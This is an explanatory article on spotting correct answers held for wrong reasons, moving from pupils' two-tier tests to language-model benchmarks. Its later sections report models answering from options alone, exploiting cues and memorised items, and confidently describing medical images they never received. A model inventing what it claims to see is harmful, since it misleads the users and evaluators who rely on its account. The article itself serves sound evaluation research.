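# Detecting right answers held for wrong reasons in language model evaluations

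## What it means to be right for the wrong reason

Being right for the wrong reason means reaching a correct answer by a method that does not support it. For example, a pupil might reduce 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the 6 in the numerator and the 6 in the denominator. The answer is correct, but the method is invalid, because crossing out the 2s in 12/24 also gives 1/4, when the correct answer is 1/2.

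A teacher who marks only the answer gives the pupil the point and doesn't learn that he simplified 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. She could ask him how he did it, and his reply would probably expose the fault if he reports his method truthfully and she reads it carefully. She could instead give him 12/24, where crossing out the twos gives 1/4 rather than 1/2, so his answer alone would reveal the fault. Or she could test the underlying idea by asking what the 6 stands for in each number. It stands for six ones in 16 and six tens in 64, so the two sixes are not a common factor, and a pupil who doesn't know that has no grounds for crossing them out.

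Test designers use two-tier items, variants and subquestions to detect right answers held for wrong reasons. A two-tier item has an answer tier and a reason tier, which asks for the justification, and it counts as correct only if both are right. A variant is a changed version of an item that the intended method still solves but a shortcut may not. A shortcut is a cue or rule that gives the right answer on the test items but is not what the test is meant to measure. A subquestion is an extra item on one concept that the main item requires.

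Education researchers encountered this problem first. *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes a twelve-year-old whose teacher considered him one of her best mathematics pupils. Benny worked alone through a self-study programme in which an aide checked his answers against a key, and he could move on with 80 percent correct. He placed the decimal point by counting the decimal places in the whole problem. This works for multiplication, and he correctly got .024 for .2 × .3 × .4, but he used the same rule for addition and got .07 for .3 + .4. To convert a fraction to a decimal, he added the numerator and denominator, so 2/10 became 1.2, and 4/11 and 11/4 both became 1.5. These rules had not stopped him from advancing, and Erlwanger discovered them only by asking him in person.

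People who test language models now face the same difficulty. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. They answer a question by continuing the text. The text they learned from may well include the exam questions and their solutions.

### Answers and understanding

Whether an answer is right and whether the answerer understands are separate matters, which gives four cases. Yasuda, Mae and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing false positives of four questions in the Force Concept Inventory*, set them out for a widely used multiple-choice test of mechanics:

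| | Understanding present | Understanding absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | True positive | False positive |
| **Answer wrong** | False negative | True negative |

A false positive is a correct answer given without the understanding the item is meant to test. If a person or model has that understanding but the answer is marked wrong, the result is a false negative. Carelessness, unclear diagrams and rigid answer keys all produce false negatives. Benny rightly complained that he lost the mark if he wrote 2/4 where the key had 1/2.

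The two mistakes need not be equally common. Hestenes and Halloun (1995), in *Interpreting the Force Concept Inventory*, put the chance of a false negative on that test at under ten percent, because the questions are easy for anyone who thinks in Newtonian terms. But random guessing among five options gives a correct answer 20% of the time. They concluded that a teacher learns much less from a right answer to a single question than from a wrong one.

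That conclusion depends on a well-made answer key, which tests for language models do not always have. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 programming tasks that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently. They found serious faults in the checking code or the task description in 59.4% of them, which made a wrong answer on those tasks weak evidence too. One task's checks, for example, required a specific function name that the description never mentioned, so many sound solutions failed.

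Nobody observes understanding directly, so the right-hand column of the table is always inferred from the reason a model gives or from its answers to a variant or a subquestion. Each of these can mislead in a different way.

### Three measures

Suppose a model answers 100 items and gets 80 right, and 60 of those 80 come with a sound reason. Answer accuracy, *A*, is the share of items with a correct answer, whatever the reason: here 0.80. Joint accuracy, *J*, is the share with both a correct answer and a sound reason: 0.60. The unsupported share is the fraction of correct answers that lack a sound reason:

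(*A* − *J*) / *A* = (0.80 − 0.60) / 0.80 = 0.25

The same 20 answers are 20% of all answers and 25% of the correct ones. When accuracy is high, the two figures are close and confusing them matters little, but the gap widens as accuracy falls. If a weaker model gets 30 of the 100 items right and 20 of those lack a sound reason, the unsupported answers are still 20% of all answers but two thirds of the correct ones. If only 20% of its *correct* answers were unsupported, there would be six of them.

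*J* also depends on how strictly the grader defines a sound reason, and this choice can affect *J* more than the choice of model. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 step-by-step solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of these, 154 reached the correct answer, and 24 of the 154 contained a genuine error (10% of all solutions and 16% of the correct ones). Eight of the errors were in a side exploration or were fixed by the model before it concluded, seven concerned supplementary claims, and seven were slips in numbers or algebra that did not affect the conclusion. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. The unsupported share of correct solutions is therefore 16% if any false step disqualifies a reason, and about 1% if the solution only needs a valid argument for its answer.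 The second standard is closer to what people ordinarily mean by a wrong reason.

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reported flawed reasoning behind 50–69% of correct answers from three small models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Other models graded each step as 1, 0.5 or 0, and a solution counted as flawed if its average fell below 0.8. One wrong step in four was therefore enough, even if the answer didn't depend on it, so the figure is not comparable with the 1% above. The three models are also well behind the current frontier, so the figure is no guide to the strongest current models.

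### Kinds of wrong reason

The simplest case is a lucky guess, where the model has no reason for its answer. A random guess on a five-option item is right one time in five, but random guesses on two such items are both right only one time in twenty-five, which is a good reason to test the same idea more than once.

A memorised answer, unlike a guess, is right every time unless someone changes the question. OpenAI's engineers found that GPT-5.2, given a task's identifier and a fragment of its description, could reproduce the human-written fix used as the reference solution. Such a model may also be able to work out the fix itself, but a passing score doesn't show whether it can.

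An answerer who takes a shortcut does apply a rule, and the rule works on the items in the test. Crossing out the sixes is one such shortcut. Another is picking the longest option on a test whose author tends to write the correct option most fully.

Then there are derivations that go wrong and still arrive. Advani gives the example of a model that has to find 15% of 80, multiplies 80 by 0.2, and writes 12. The multiplier should have been 0.15, but 80 × 0.2 is 16, so a second mistake exactly undoes the first. (One may suspect that the 12 came first and the working afterwards, which raises the question of faithfulness: whether a stated reason reflects what actually produced the answer.)

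In the two bad solutions that Yeadon and colleagues found, the final answer was right because the question was too coarse for the error to affect it, not because errors cancelled. Part of one question asked whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when a mute sits on the bridge. The model answered "down", reasoning that the amplitude decreases. The frequency does go down, but because of the added mass. The other question asked how many of a set of calculated values lie below 14. The model argued, wrongly, that two of them coincide exactly. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so the count was still right.

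The hardest case is a valid rule other than the one the test was built to measure. A pupil might reduce 16/64 by repeatedly halving the numerator and denominator: 8/32, 4/16, 2/8, 1/4. Each step is valid, but if the item was meant to test whether he can find a greatest common factor, he hasn't shown that he can, and his method fails on 15/45. Another pupil might find the greatest common factor by repeatedly subtracting the smaller number from the larger, a method that her class never covered but that works on every fraction. A grader who looks only for the textbook method would fail both pupils.

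Researchers disagree about whether to call such cases errors. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models for the rules behind their solutions to ConceptARC grid puzzles. They labelled these cases "correct-unintended" and stated that they do not consider them incorrect. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue more broadly that a departure from human methods is not in itself a sign that a solution lacks generality. On their view, a model can add if it uses a general algorithm, even an unfamiliar one, but not if it relies on a giant table of memorised sums. That seems right for a test of arithmetic, but the argument has less force for a test of *humanlike* reasoning, where departures from human concepts are what is being studied. An evaluator should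 at least count valid but unintended rules separately, because including them in the unsupported share assumes an answer to the disagreement.

### How language models are scored

Most tests of language models score only the answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test items with a scoring rule) from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 81.3% used exact matching, where the response must agree with a stored answer, and 40.7% used only exact matching. Multiple-choice items appeared in 40.0%. A typical benchmark is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems meant to test multi-step mathematical reasoning, where the score depends on whether a short final answer matches the key.

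Current models usually write a good deal of text before that final answer. This text, the chain of thought, is part of the model's computation as well as a record of it. A model that must answer at once can do only a limited amount of computation, and each piece of intermediate text gives it something further to build on. For an evaluator, the chain of thought is also a possible stated reason, a justification the model gives in words. Graders commonly discard it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), for instance, removed the internal reasoning before an automatic judge saw the response. That is sensible if the aim is to measure correct output, but it leaves *A* as the only measure anyone can compute.

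### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists describe the gap between answers and understanding with the terms performance and competence, which go back to the linguist Noam Chomsky in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while a student who knows the material but panics performs badly despite having it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that passing a single test does not establish that a model has a capacity, and failing it does not prove that the model lacks it.

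Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models mostly remember that a model can succeed without the competence being tested, and forget that it can fail despite having it. In one of their examples, an evaluator can ask a model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is the better sentence, or can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two. Comparing probabilities often gives better results, because the explicit question also requires a judgement about grammar, which is a different skill from tracking it. A reason tier, which asks the model to justify its answer, makes a similar extra demand. Some models, like some pupils, will solve a problem properly and explain it badly, so a test that adds a reason tier to catch false positives can create false negatives.

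Detecting right answers held for wrong reasons matters because a score is mainly useful as a prediction. The digit-crossing rule gives correct results for 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98, and for no other two-digit fraction below 1 except trivial cases such as 10/20 or 30/40, where both numbers end in zero. A pupil who used the rule would score 100% on a test of those four fractions and zero on a test of 12/24, 13/39 and 14/42. Bean and colleagues use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability it claims to measure. In their less contrived example, the AIME, a mathematics contest that allows no calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's success there would not predict its performance on larger numbers.

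Even when no wrong reason is involved, one correct answer to one wording can overstate a model's reliability. Kelly and colleagues wrote elementary questions in families of four close variants and put them to 18 models. The five best were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When the researchers required four correct tries on each of the four variants, the average fell to 85.8%. Some of that drop comes from repetition alone, since a model with an independent 97% chance on every attempt would get all sixteen right only about 61% of the time. The models did much better than 61%, which means their failures are concentrated in particular families of questions, but a single-try average doesn't show which ones.

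## How two-tier tests for students work

Erlwanger found out how Benny calculated by talking to him, but a teacher can't interview every pupil after every test. A two-tier test is meant to gather some of the same information in writing from a whole class at once.

The idea goes back to Tamir, a biology education researcher who proposed in 1971 that multiple-choice items use students' actual mistaken ideas as the wrong options and require students to justify their choice, according to Treagust's *Diagnostic assessment in science as a means to improving teaching*. In 1989 he reported that these justifications were a sensitive and effective way to assess meaningful learning. His 1990 study showed that they were needed because students who chose the correct answer could not always justify it, according to *A Review and Comparison of Diagnostic Instruments to Identify Students' Misconceptions*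 (Kaltakci Gurel, Eryılmaz and McDermott, 2015).

Written justifications take a long time to mark. They are also often too short to show what the student understands, as Fulmer, Chu and colleagues (2015) point out in *Is it harder to know or to reason?* In the 1980s Treagust therefore turned the justification into a second multiple-choice question. With Haslam he published a test of this kind on photosynthesis and respiration in 1987, and other researchers soon wrote more for chemistry and physics. The format has remained a minority choice. Kaltakci Gurel and colleagues reviewed 273 studies of science misconceptions from 1980 to 2014 and found two-tier tests in 9% of them, against 53% for interviews. (Another 4% used three or four tiers, which add confidence ratings.)

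### Writing the items

In Treagust's procedure, the test writer starts by listing the propositions a student should know, such as "magnesium oxide consists of ions", and drawing a map of how the concepts in them are connected.

Next, the test writer finds out what students wrongly believe. Some of these beliefs are already described in the research literature. To find others, she asks students who have taken the topic to explain their answers in their own words, and interviews some of them without a fixed script. She then writes the items. The answer tier usually has two to four options. The reason tier usually has four, one correct and the others wrong explanations that students have given. Finally, she checks the items against a grid of the propositions and concepts to make sure the test covers them fairly.

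The interviews and free responses are the most laborious part, but the test depends on them. If an expert invents three wrong reasons, students may find them all silly and choose the right one by elimination. A short list can also omit what a student really thinks. Liu, Lee and Linn (2011), in *An Investigation of Explanation Multiple-Choice Items in Science Assessment*, built their reason tiers from about 3,500 written explanations that students had given on earlier tests. They often found more than four popular views on a question, so they listed six reasons instead of four.

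A test made this way can identify particular misconceptions as well as count right answers. Treagust and three colleagues gave 915 Year 10 students a 19-item test on identifying substances by their chemical reactions, and found 18 misconceptions that at least 10% of the students held. For example, a solid sometimes forms when a reagent is added to a solution, then disappears when more is added. It disappears because it reacts with the extra reagent to form something soluble, but 29% of the students thought the extra liquid gave it more room to dissolve.

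### A worked example

One of the items in Treagust's review, which he wrote with Tan for pupils aged 14 to 16, concerns the compound of magnesium and oxygen. Pupils decide whether it is true or false that this compound can serve as a heat-resistant lining for furnace walls, and then choose one of four reasons. Treagust doesn't interpret the reasons one by one, but the chemistry suggests what each choice would reveal:

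| Reason | What a pupil who chooses it probably thinks |
|---|---|
| A. The lattice (the regular arrangement of particles) resembles that of silicon | Magnesium oxide is a network of atoms that share electrons, as silicon is |
| B. The covalent bonds between magnesium and oxygen atoms are strong | Strong bonds explain the heat resistance, but the atoms share electrons |
| C. The forces between magnesium oxide molecules are weak | Magnesium oxide consists of separate molecules |
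| D. Strong ionic forces hold the magnesium and oxide ions in the lattice | Magnesium has given electrons to oxygen, and the resulting charged particles attract each other strongly |

The statement is true and D is the correct reason. Treagust notes that the answer tier is relatively easy at this level and that the reason tier probes understanding. A pupil who has only heard that furnaces have magnesium oxide linings will answer "true" and may well choose A or B.

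Some of the three wrong reasons are closer to correct than others. A pupil who chooses B understands that a substance resists heat if strong forces hold its particles together, and is mistaken only about the kind of force. Weak forces between molecules, as in C, would make the substance melt easily, so answering "false" with C is a coherent mistake, while answering "true" with C is contradictory and suggests a guess or a misreading. A teacher needs to see both choices to tell these cases apart.

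### How far guessing gets

A pupil who guesses blindly on this item has a 1 in 2 chance of getting the answer right and a 1 in 4 chance of getting the reason right, so he has a 1 in 8 chance of getting both right. A pupil who knows the answer but guesses the reason has a 1 in 4 chance of getting both right. The test is meant to catch the second pupil, but he is twice as likely as the blind guesser to get both parts right.

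Joint accuracy therefore includes some correctly guessed reasons. Suppose students who answer correctly without a sound reason guess at random among the four reasons offered. A quarter of them will choose the correct reason, so the test detects only three quarters of the unsupported answers, and the true unsupported share is 4/3 of the measured share. In the earlier example of 80 right answers, this correction would raise the unsupported share from 25% to about 33%.

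The assumption that pupils guess evenly is doubtful, though. A pupil who believes that magnesium and oxygen share electrons will always choose B and never get D by luck, so a correction for guessing would overstate the number of lucky answers. Another benefit of using students' own mistakes as options is that they attract pupils who would otherwise have to guess.

A pupil who knows nothing about magnesium oxide can also beat blind guessing by choosing an answer and a reason that fit together. Reasons A, B and D all support "true" (A only for someone who knows that silicon withstands heat), and C supports "false". If he picks a reason at random and then the answer it supports, he gets the answer right 3 times in 4. He gets both the answer and the reason right 1 time in 4, twice the rate for blind guessing.

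### Scoring rules

Treagust counts an item as correct only if both choices are right. Other researchers give a point for each tier, or give full credit for a correct pair and half credit for a correct answer alone. For an item with two answers and four reasons, the expected scores of the two kinds of guesser are:

| Scoring rule | Guesses both | Knows the answer, guesses the reason |
|---|---|---|
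| Answer only | 50% | 100% |
| Both tiers required | 12.5% | 25% |
| One point per tier | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Full credit for both, half for the answer alone | 31.25% | 62.5% |

Giving credit only when both the answer and the reason are right is clearly the best protection against false positives, but it gives a student who knows a fact and can't explain it the same score as one who knows nothing. Xiao, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Multilevel Rasch Modeling of Two-Tier Multiple Choice Test*, object that this hides the middle stages of learning. They also criticise giving one point per tier, because a student who knows the answer but not the reason gets the same middle score as one who picks the right reason with the wrong answer. Fulmer and colleagues add that scoring the tiers separately treats it as acceptable to combine a correct reason with an answer that contradicts it.

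Giving half credit for the answer alone removes that ambiguity, but only by assuming that students know an answer before they can explain it. *Overview of couplet scoring in content-focused physics assessments* (2023) mentions that some tests also give credit for a reason that fits a *wrong* answer. Under such a rule, a student who chose "false" with reason C would earn some credit. This may be useful to a teacher who wants to know whether her pupils think coherently, but the score no longer measures whether they are right.

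To find right answers held for wrong reasons, an evaluator needs both answer accuracy and joint accuracy, which a single total doesn't provide. If each tier is worth one point, a class that averages 70% might have 80% of the answers and 60% of the reasons right, or the reverse.

### Is explaining harder than knowing?

Half credit for the answer alone makes sense if students generally learn an answer before they can explain it. Researchers have examined whether they do with the Lawson Classroom Test of Scientific Reasoning, a widely used test that Lawson published in 1978 and later revised. It covers conservation, proportions, the control of variables, probability and the testing of hypotheses. Most of its questions come in pairs, one about the answer and one about the reasoning (*Resource Letter RBAI-2*, 2018). The current version has twelve pairs.

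The usual tool is the Rasch model, which gives the probability that a particular person answers a particular item correctly. As Planinic, Boone and colleagues (2019) explain, it depends on only two quantities, the person's ability and the item's difficulty. If θ is the ability and *b* the difficulty, then

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

When a person's ability equals an item's difficulty, the probability of a correct response is 50%. It is 73% when ability is one unit higher than difficulty and 27% when ability is one unit lower. A computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from everyone's responses. Researchers can then treat each answer and each reason as a separate item and compare how difficult they are.

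Xiao and colleagues applied the model to Lawson test results from four very different populations, ranging from middle school to the early university years. They compared how closely the model's predictions fitted the responses under several scoring rules. No rule was best everywhere, since the fit depended on both the population and the design of the items. Mixtures of rules gave the most reliable fit, and Xiao and colleagues suggest a three-step procedure for choosing a mixture to suit a particular test and population. They also found that giving a correct explanation is harder than knowing the answer.

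Fulmer and colleagues analysed two tests and compared four models of student ability for each: one with a single ability, one with separate abilities for answers and reasons, one with a separate ability for each topic, and one with both separations. The last model fitted best for both tests.

In their first test, 2,382 secondary students in Korea and Singapore answered eight two-tier questions on light. The reasons were harder than the answers, with an average difficulty of −0.02 against −0.61. A student of average ability, which the researchers set at zero, had about a 50% chance of choosing the right reason and a 65% chance of choosing the right answer. Nearly all of the gap came from the questions on how light travels. On the questions about how we see objects, the chances were 50% for the reason and 54% for the answer.

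The second was the Lawson test, which 582 undergraduates at an American university took. On average, the reasons were slightly easier to get right than the answers, but the gap varied by topic. The two tiers were equally difficult in questions about controlling variables. On proportional reasoning, a student of average ability had a 36% chance of getting the answer right and a 60% chance of getting the reason right. Perhaps it is easier to recognise a sensible explanation of how to scale a quantity than to scale it.

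Fulmer and colleagues set average ability at zero separately for answers and for reasons, so they can't tell whether the reasons in the test on light are harder or the students are worse at giving reasons. The difference may not matter to a teacher, but a test writer who wants to give extra weight to the harder tier would need to know.

Bao, Xiao and colleagues (2018) examined the validity of the Lawson test and found design flaws in five of its twelve pairs. These pairs drew many inconsistent responses, where one tier was right and the other wrong. If a reason tier is confusing, students who understand the topic will choose the wrong reason, and scoring by joint accuracy will count their correct answers as unsupported. A high share of unsupported answers on one item may therefore be evidence that the item is flawed. Zhou, Liu and colleagues analyse which combinations of answers and reasons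 students choose on the control-of-variables pairs, rather than relying on a total score. Their study covers students from fourth grade to college in the United States and China.

That leaves "explaining is harder than knowing" as a tendency with clear exceptions. A test writer has to check it for each item.

### Asking why the other options are wrong

A student who knows the right answer needs only one lucky choice to pass an ordinary reason tier. Frank-Bolton, Lawson and colleagues, in *The Justification Effect on Two-Tier Multiple-Choice Exams*, made luck less likely by asking students to explain why each of the wrong options is wrong. (This is Michelle Lawson, not the author of the reasoning test.)

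In one example, a student learning Python has to choose the line of code that prints "Hello, my name is Rose." One of the three options joins the pieces of text correctly. Another lacks the letter *f* before the quotation mark, so Python prints the names of the variables instead of their contents. The third separates the pieces with commas, which adds unwanted spaces. The student then gives each option a label from a list of eight. The list contains "this is correct", "I don't know", "other", the true fault of each wrong option, and three plausible faults that apply to none of them. A student who knows the right option but guesses each of the two faults from the five listed would get both right 1 time in 25.

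The researchers defined the justification effect, or J-effect, as a student's overall grade minus the grade on the answers alone. The overall grade was the average of the two tiers, so the J-effect is half the difference between them. On the first exam in spring 2023, a class of 30 averaged 81.3% on the answers and 75.3% on the justifications, which gave an overall grade of 78.3% and a J-effect of −3.0 points. The J-effect was −2.9 points on the second exam and −10.3 on the third, the only one where the scores on the two tiers differed significantly.

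The J-effect is an average of points, so a small one, such as −3, can conceal many correct answers with flawed justifications. On the first spring exam, students got 76.7% of the answers right, and 59.1% right with full marks for the justification. So 23% of the correct answers lacked a full justification. The share was 25% on the second exam and 52% on the third. It was 26% on an exam the previous autumn, where students wrote their justifications instead of choosing them.

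Frank-Bolton and colleagues average these four figures to 31% and conclude that a third of the correct responses showed a lack of full understanding. Without the third spring exam, which the researchers consider unusual, the average is about 25%. The course was graded pass or fail, and by that exam most students knew they would pass, so they took it less seriously.

Even 25% is probably too high an estimate of answers held for wrong reasons, because a student who knows exactly why the first line of code works still loses marks if she misjudges what the third line would print. The design can also miss a lack of understanding. The only justification it accepts for the right option is "this is correct", so a student never has to explain why the code works. She can validly reach the answer by eliminating the other two options without understanding the code she chose.

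More usefully for teachers, the study found that the J-effect did not correlate with the overall grade, so some students with good marks had large gaps between their answers and their justifications. The format also takes little time to use. The researchers needed 10 to 15 minutes to write a question from scratch, and the computer marked the listed justifications instantly, while the written ones had taken about five minutes per student.

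### What the chosen reason may not show

All of these figures depend on the assumption that students choose a reason because they believe it. Griffard and Wandersee challenged that assumption in 2001. According to Kaltakci Gurel and colleagues, the pair asked six college students to think aloud while taking Haslam and Treagust's photosynthesis test. The pair found that students used test-taking strategies to choose reasons, and questioned whether such a test diagnoses what students believe.

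Such strategies can make a student's understanding look better or worse than it is. A student who chooses the right reason because it sounds like a textbook produces the kind of false positive that the reason tier was supposed to prevent. If the same strategy leads him to a wrong reason, his teacher will think he has a misconception that he doesn't hold.

Six students are too few to show how common this behaviour is. The study also used only one test on one topic, and Haslam and Treagust had written it for secondary pupils, not college students. Thinking aloud may also change how people choose, since someone who has to keep talking may voice a strategy he would not otherwise have used. The study therefore can't establish a rate, but it is still useful evidence. If only one student in a hundred used such strategies, a random group of six would include at least one of them just 6% of the time,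 so the behaviour is unlikely to be very rare, at least among students like these.

Liu and colleagues gave ten multiple-choice questions on energy to a much larger group, 794 pupils in the sixth and seventh grades. Each pupil chose a reason from a list for five randomly selected questions and wrote a reason for the other five. On the six questions where the same key words appeared in both tiers, at least 80% of the pupils who saw the list chose a reason that matched their answer. For example, a pupil who blamed global warming on the thinning ozone layer could find a reason that mentioned the ozone layer. On the four questions without this overlap, only 52% to 65% chose a matching reason. The researchers suspect that some pupils matched words without understanding the explanation, but they would need to hear pupils think aloud to be sure.

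A list of reasons can also give away the answer. Pupils could change their answers after seeing the reasons, so Liu and colleagues checked whether those who saw a list did better on the answer tier than those who had to write their own reasons. On seven of the ten questions there was no significant difference. On one question, however, 38% of the pupils who saw the list answered correctly, against 18% of those who didn't. On another it was 51% against 41%, and on a third the list seemed to do harm, with 65% against 73%. A computer-based test can keep the list from influencing the answer by locking the answer before it displays the reasons.

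Liu and colleagues also left the most complete explanations out of their lists, because these would have been much longer than the other options and pupils might have recognised them by their length.

Written reasons avoid these hints but are harder to give. On the question with the largest difference, a pupil of average ability had a 46% chance of scoring zero when choosing a reason from the list and an 80% chance when writing one. The strongest pupils had a 96% chance of full marks with the list and a 50% chance when writing. Some of them presumably recognised a good explanation but could not write one, while others may have understood the science but expressed it badly.

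## How models reach right answers without the knowledge being tested

A language model normally starts each session without memory of earlier ones, so an evaluator can give it the same item in full, then without the question, then without the picture. A teacher would learn little by doing this with a pupil, who would remember the item. If the model still beats chance with either part missing, the rest of the item contains a cue or the model learned the item beforehand.

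### Options without the question

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models the options of multiple-choice items but withheld the questions. They drew 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (57 subjects, at college level) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge). Every model scored well above chance. On ARC, where random guessing among four options gives 25%, GPT-5 chose the right option for 55.7% of the items and Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and weaker model, for 44%.

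Some of GPT-5's right answers were lucky guesses. If it could work out the answer from the options on a share *k* of the ARC items and guessed at random on the rest, then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.557, so *k* is about 0.41, or roughly two items in five.

The researchers sorted 180 chains of thought from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 by strategy. Some showed plain shortcuts, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Another item asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, but Gemini received only the options (car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle), not the question. It correctly picked the engine as the one thing that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini wrongly picked the glass bottle as the odd one out.

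More often, the models used knowledge of the subject. They recalled facts, ruled out options that were false in themselves, or tried to work out the missing question. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) gives an example where a shortcut and an inference lead to the same option. The options include styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model can choose the can because it is the only drink. It can also reason that the other three do not degrade, so the question is probably about recycling and the answer is the can.

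Inferring the question is not obviously cheating, because the model has to know what people can recycle, which is presumably what the item tests. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger compare such inference to the informed guess of a student with partial knowledge, and argue that success without the question does not by itself show that a benchmark is flawed. That seems right, but the inference needs a list of options, which is rarely available outside a test. For example, someone who asks a chatbot what to put in the recycling bin doesn't give it a list of possible answers.

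It is also hard to tell how often the inference produced the answer. When the models guessed the missing ARC question, their guess matched the real one in 83% of cases where they chose the right option and 9% where they chose a wrong one. A good guess at the question may have led them to the right option, or they may have picked an option first and made up a question to fit it. A model that picks the can as the odd one out will tend to arrive at a question about recycling, while a model that picks motor oil will not. The researchers treat the chains of thought only as soft evidence. They also can't rule out that the models partly remembered the questions, though no guess matched an original word for word.

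This uncertainty affects any estimate of how common shortcuts are. *BenchMarker* had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 vote on answers and guess the questions from the options alone. It counted a shortcut only if the vote was right and the guessed question was wrong. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about popular misconceptions, the models could solve 83% of items from the options, but only 6% met this stricter definition. If the models sometimes chose an answer first and made up the question afterwards, 6% is too low.

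### Image questions without the image

Some items include evidence, such as an X-ray, that the answer is supposed to depend on. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from two sets of medical questions named after the journals NEJM and JAMA. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the first set and from 86.6% to 82.9% on the second. A written case history often contains enough for a diagnosis, so these results are not alarming in themselves.

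The researchers therefore selected 175 NEJM items that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 still got 37.7% of them right without the image, compared with 66.3% with it and 20% by chance. GPT-4o scored 3.4%, the lowest of the models tested, because it usually declined to answer, which is the most sensible response to a question about a missing picture.

Replacing the wrong options with options from unrelated items gave a clue to how GPT-5 answered questions without the image. When all four wrong options were replaced, accuracy with the image rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, but accuracy without it fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, which is exactly chance. Many of these questions ask little more than what the diagnosis is, so the model must have relied on the original set of options. It may have inferred the right diagnosis from the others that a doctor might confuse with it, or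 it may have recognised the whole set from a published item it had memorised.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, ran a broader version of the test with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Gemini (2.5 Pro and 3 Pro). Across six benchmarks of image and video questions, the models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy when the researchers removed the visual material. This measure makes no allowance for chance. A model that scores 70% on yes/no questions with the images would keep 71% of its accuracy by tossing a coin. It is better to subtract the chance rate from both scores before comparing them, as in the last column here:

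| Model and items | With image | Without image | Share of above-chance score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 175 NEJM items that need the image (Gu and colleagues) | 66.3% | 37.7% | 38% |
| GPT-5.1, 2,000 items from MedXpertQA, a medical benchmark (Asadi and colleagues) | 65.5% | 43.9% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6, 140 Polish exam items that depend mainly on the image (Pokrywka and colleagues) | 73.6% | 54.3% | 64% |

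The items differ too much for the rows to show a trend across models, but even the lowest figure is substantial.

The Polish items come from *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues, 2026), which uses specialist exams for doctors and dentists. A model can answer one of these questions correctly using medical knowledge, without being able to read a scan. The question shows a brain scan taken after an injury and asks which of five statements about the condition is false. Four statements describe bleeding between the skull and the dura, the outermost membrane around the brain. The fifth attributes the bleeding to veins that usually bleed beneath the dura. Anyone who knows the two conditions can pick out the fifth statement without seeing the scan or even the question.

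Chain-of-thought reasoning seems to help models infer answers without seeing the image. On the 140 items that depend mainly on the image, it raised GPT-5.6's accuracy from 42.9% to 54.3% without the image, but only from 72.1% to 73.6% with it.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model, based on Qwen 2.5, on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions therefore contains strong cues to the answers. But a general-purpose model that has not trained on those questions may not have learned the cues.

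GPT-5.1 did worse on most categories of question when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. When they said nothing, it answered as though it had the image. An evaluator who tells the model about the missing image may therefore underestimate how well it can answer from the text alone, so Pokrywka and colleagues did not mention the omission.

As one remedy, Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every item that any tested model answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed 77% of a microscopy benchmark with five options per item. But if the three models had guessed independently at random, the filter would still have removed about 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the items. GPT-5.1 then scored 15.4% on the remaining items even with the images, below the 20% chance rate. The filter probably favours items whose text suggests a wrong answer, so the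 score on the filtered benchmark does not measure vision alone.

A reason tier may miss these answers if the grader reads only the text, because Asadi and colleagues found that models described images they had never received in the same confident detail as real ones. *OpenMedReason* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a test that replaced each image with a blank one. Accuracy fell by roughly 25%, while scores for the written reasoning fell by 30–51%. Scores for perception and for connecting the evidence to the answer fell most, and scores for general medical knowledge fell least. A model can give correct medical facts without the image, so a grader has to check specifically what the model claims to see.

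### Items the model has already seen

Contamination occurs when test items appear in a model's training text. Developers rarely publish that text, so researchers look for indirect signs. The *BenchMarker* program searches the web for a question and its correct answer, and a language model judges whether the results contain the item itself or just the relevant facts. In an audit of up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks, the program found 47% of the TruthfulQA items and 45% of the MMLU items online.

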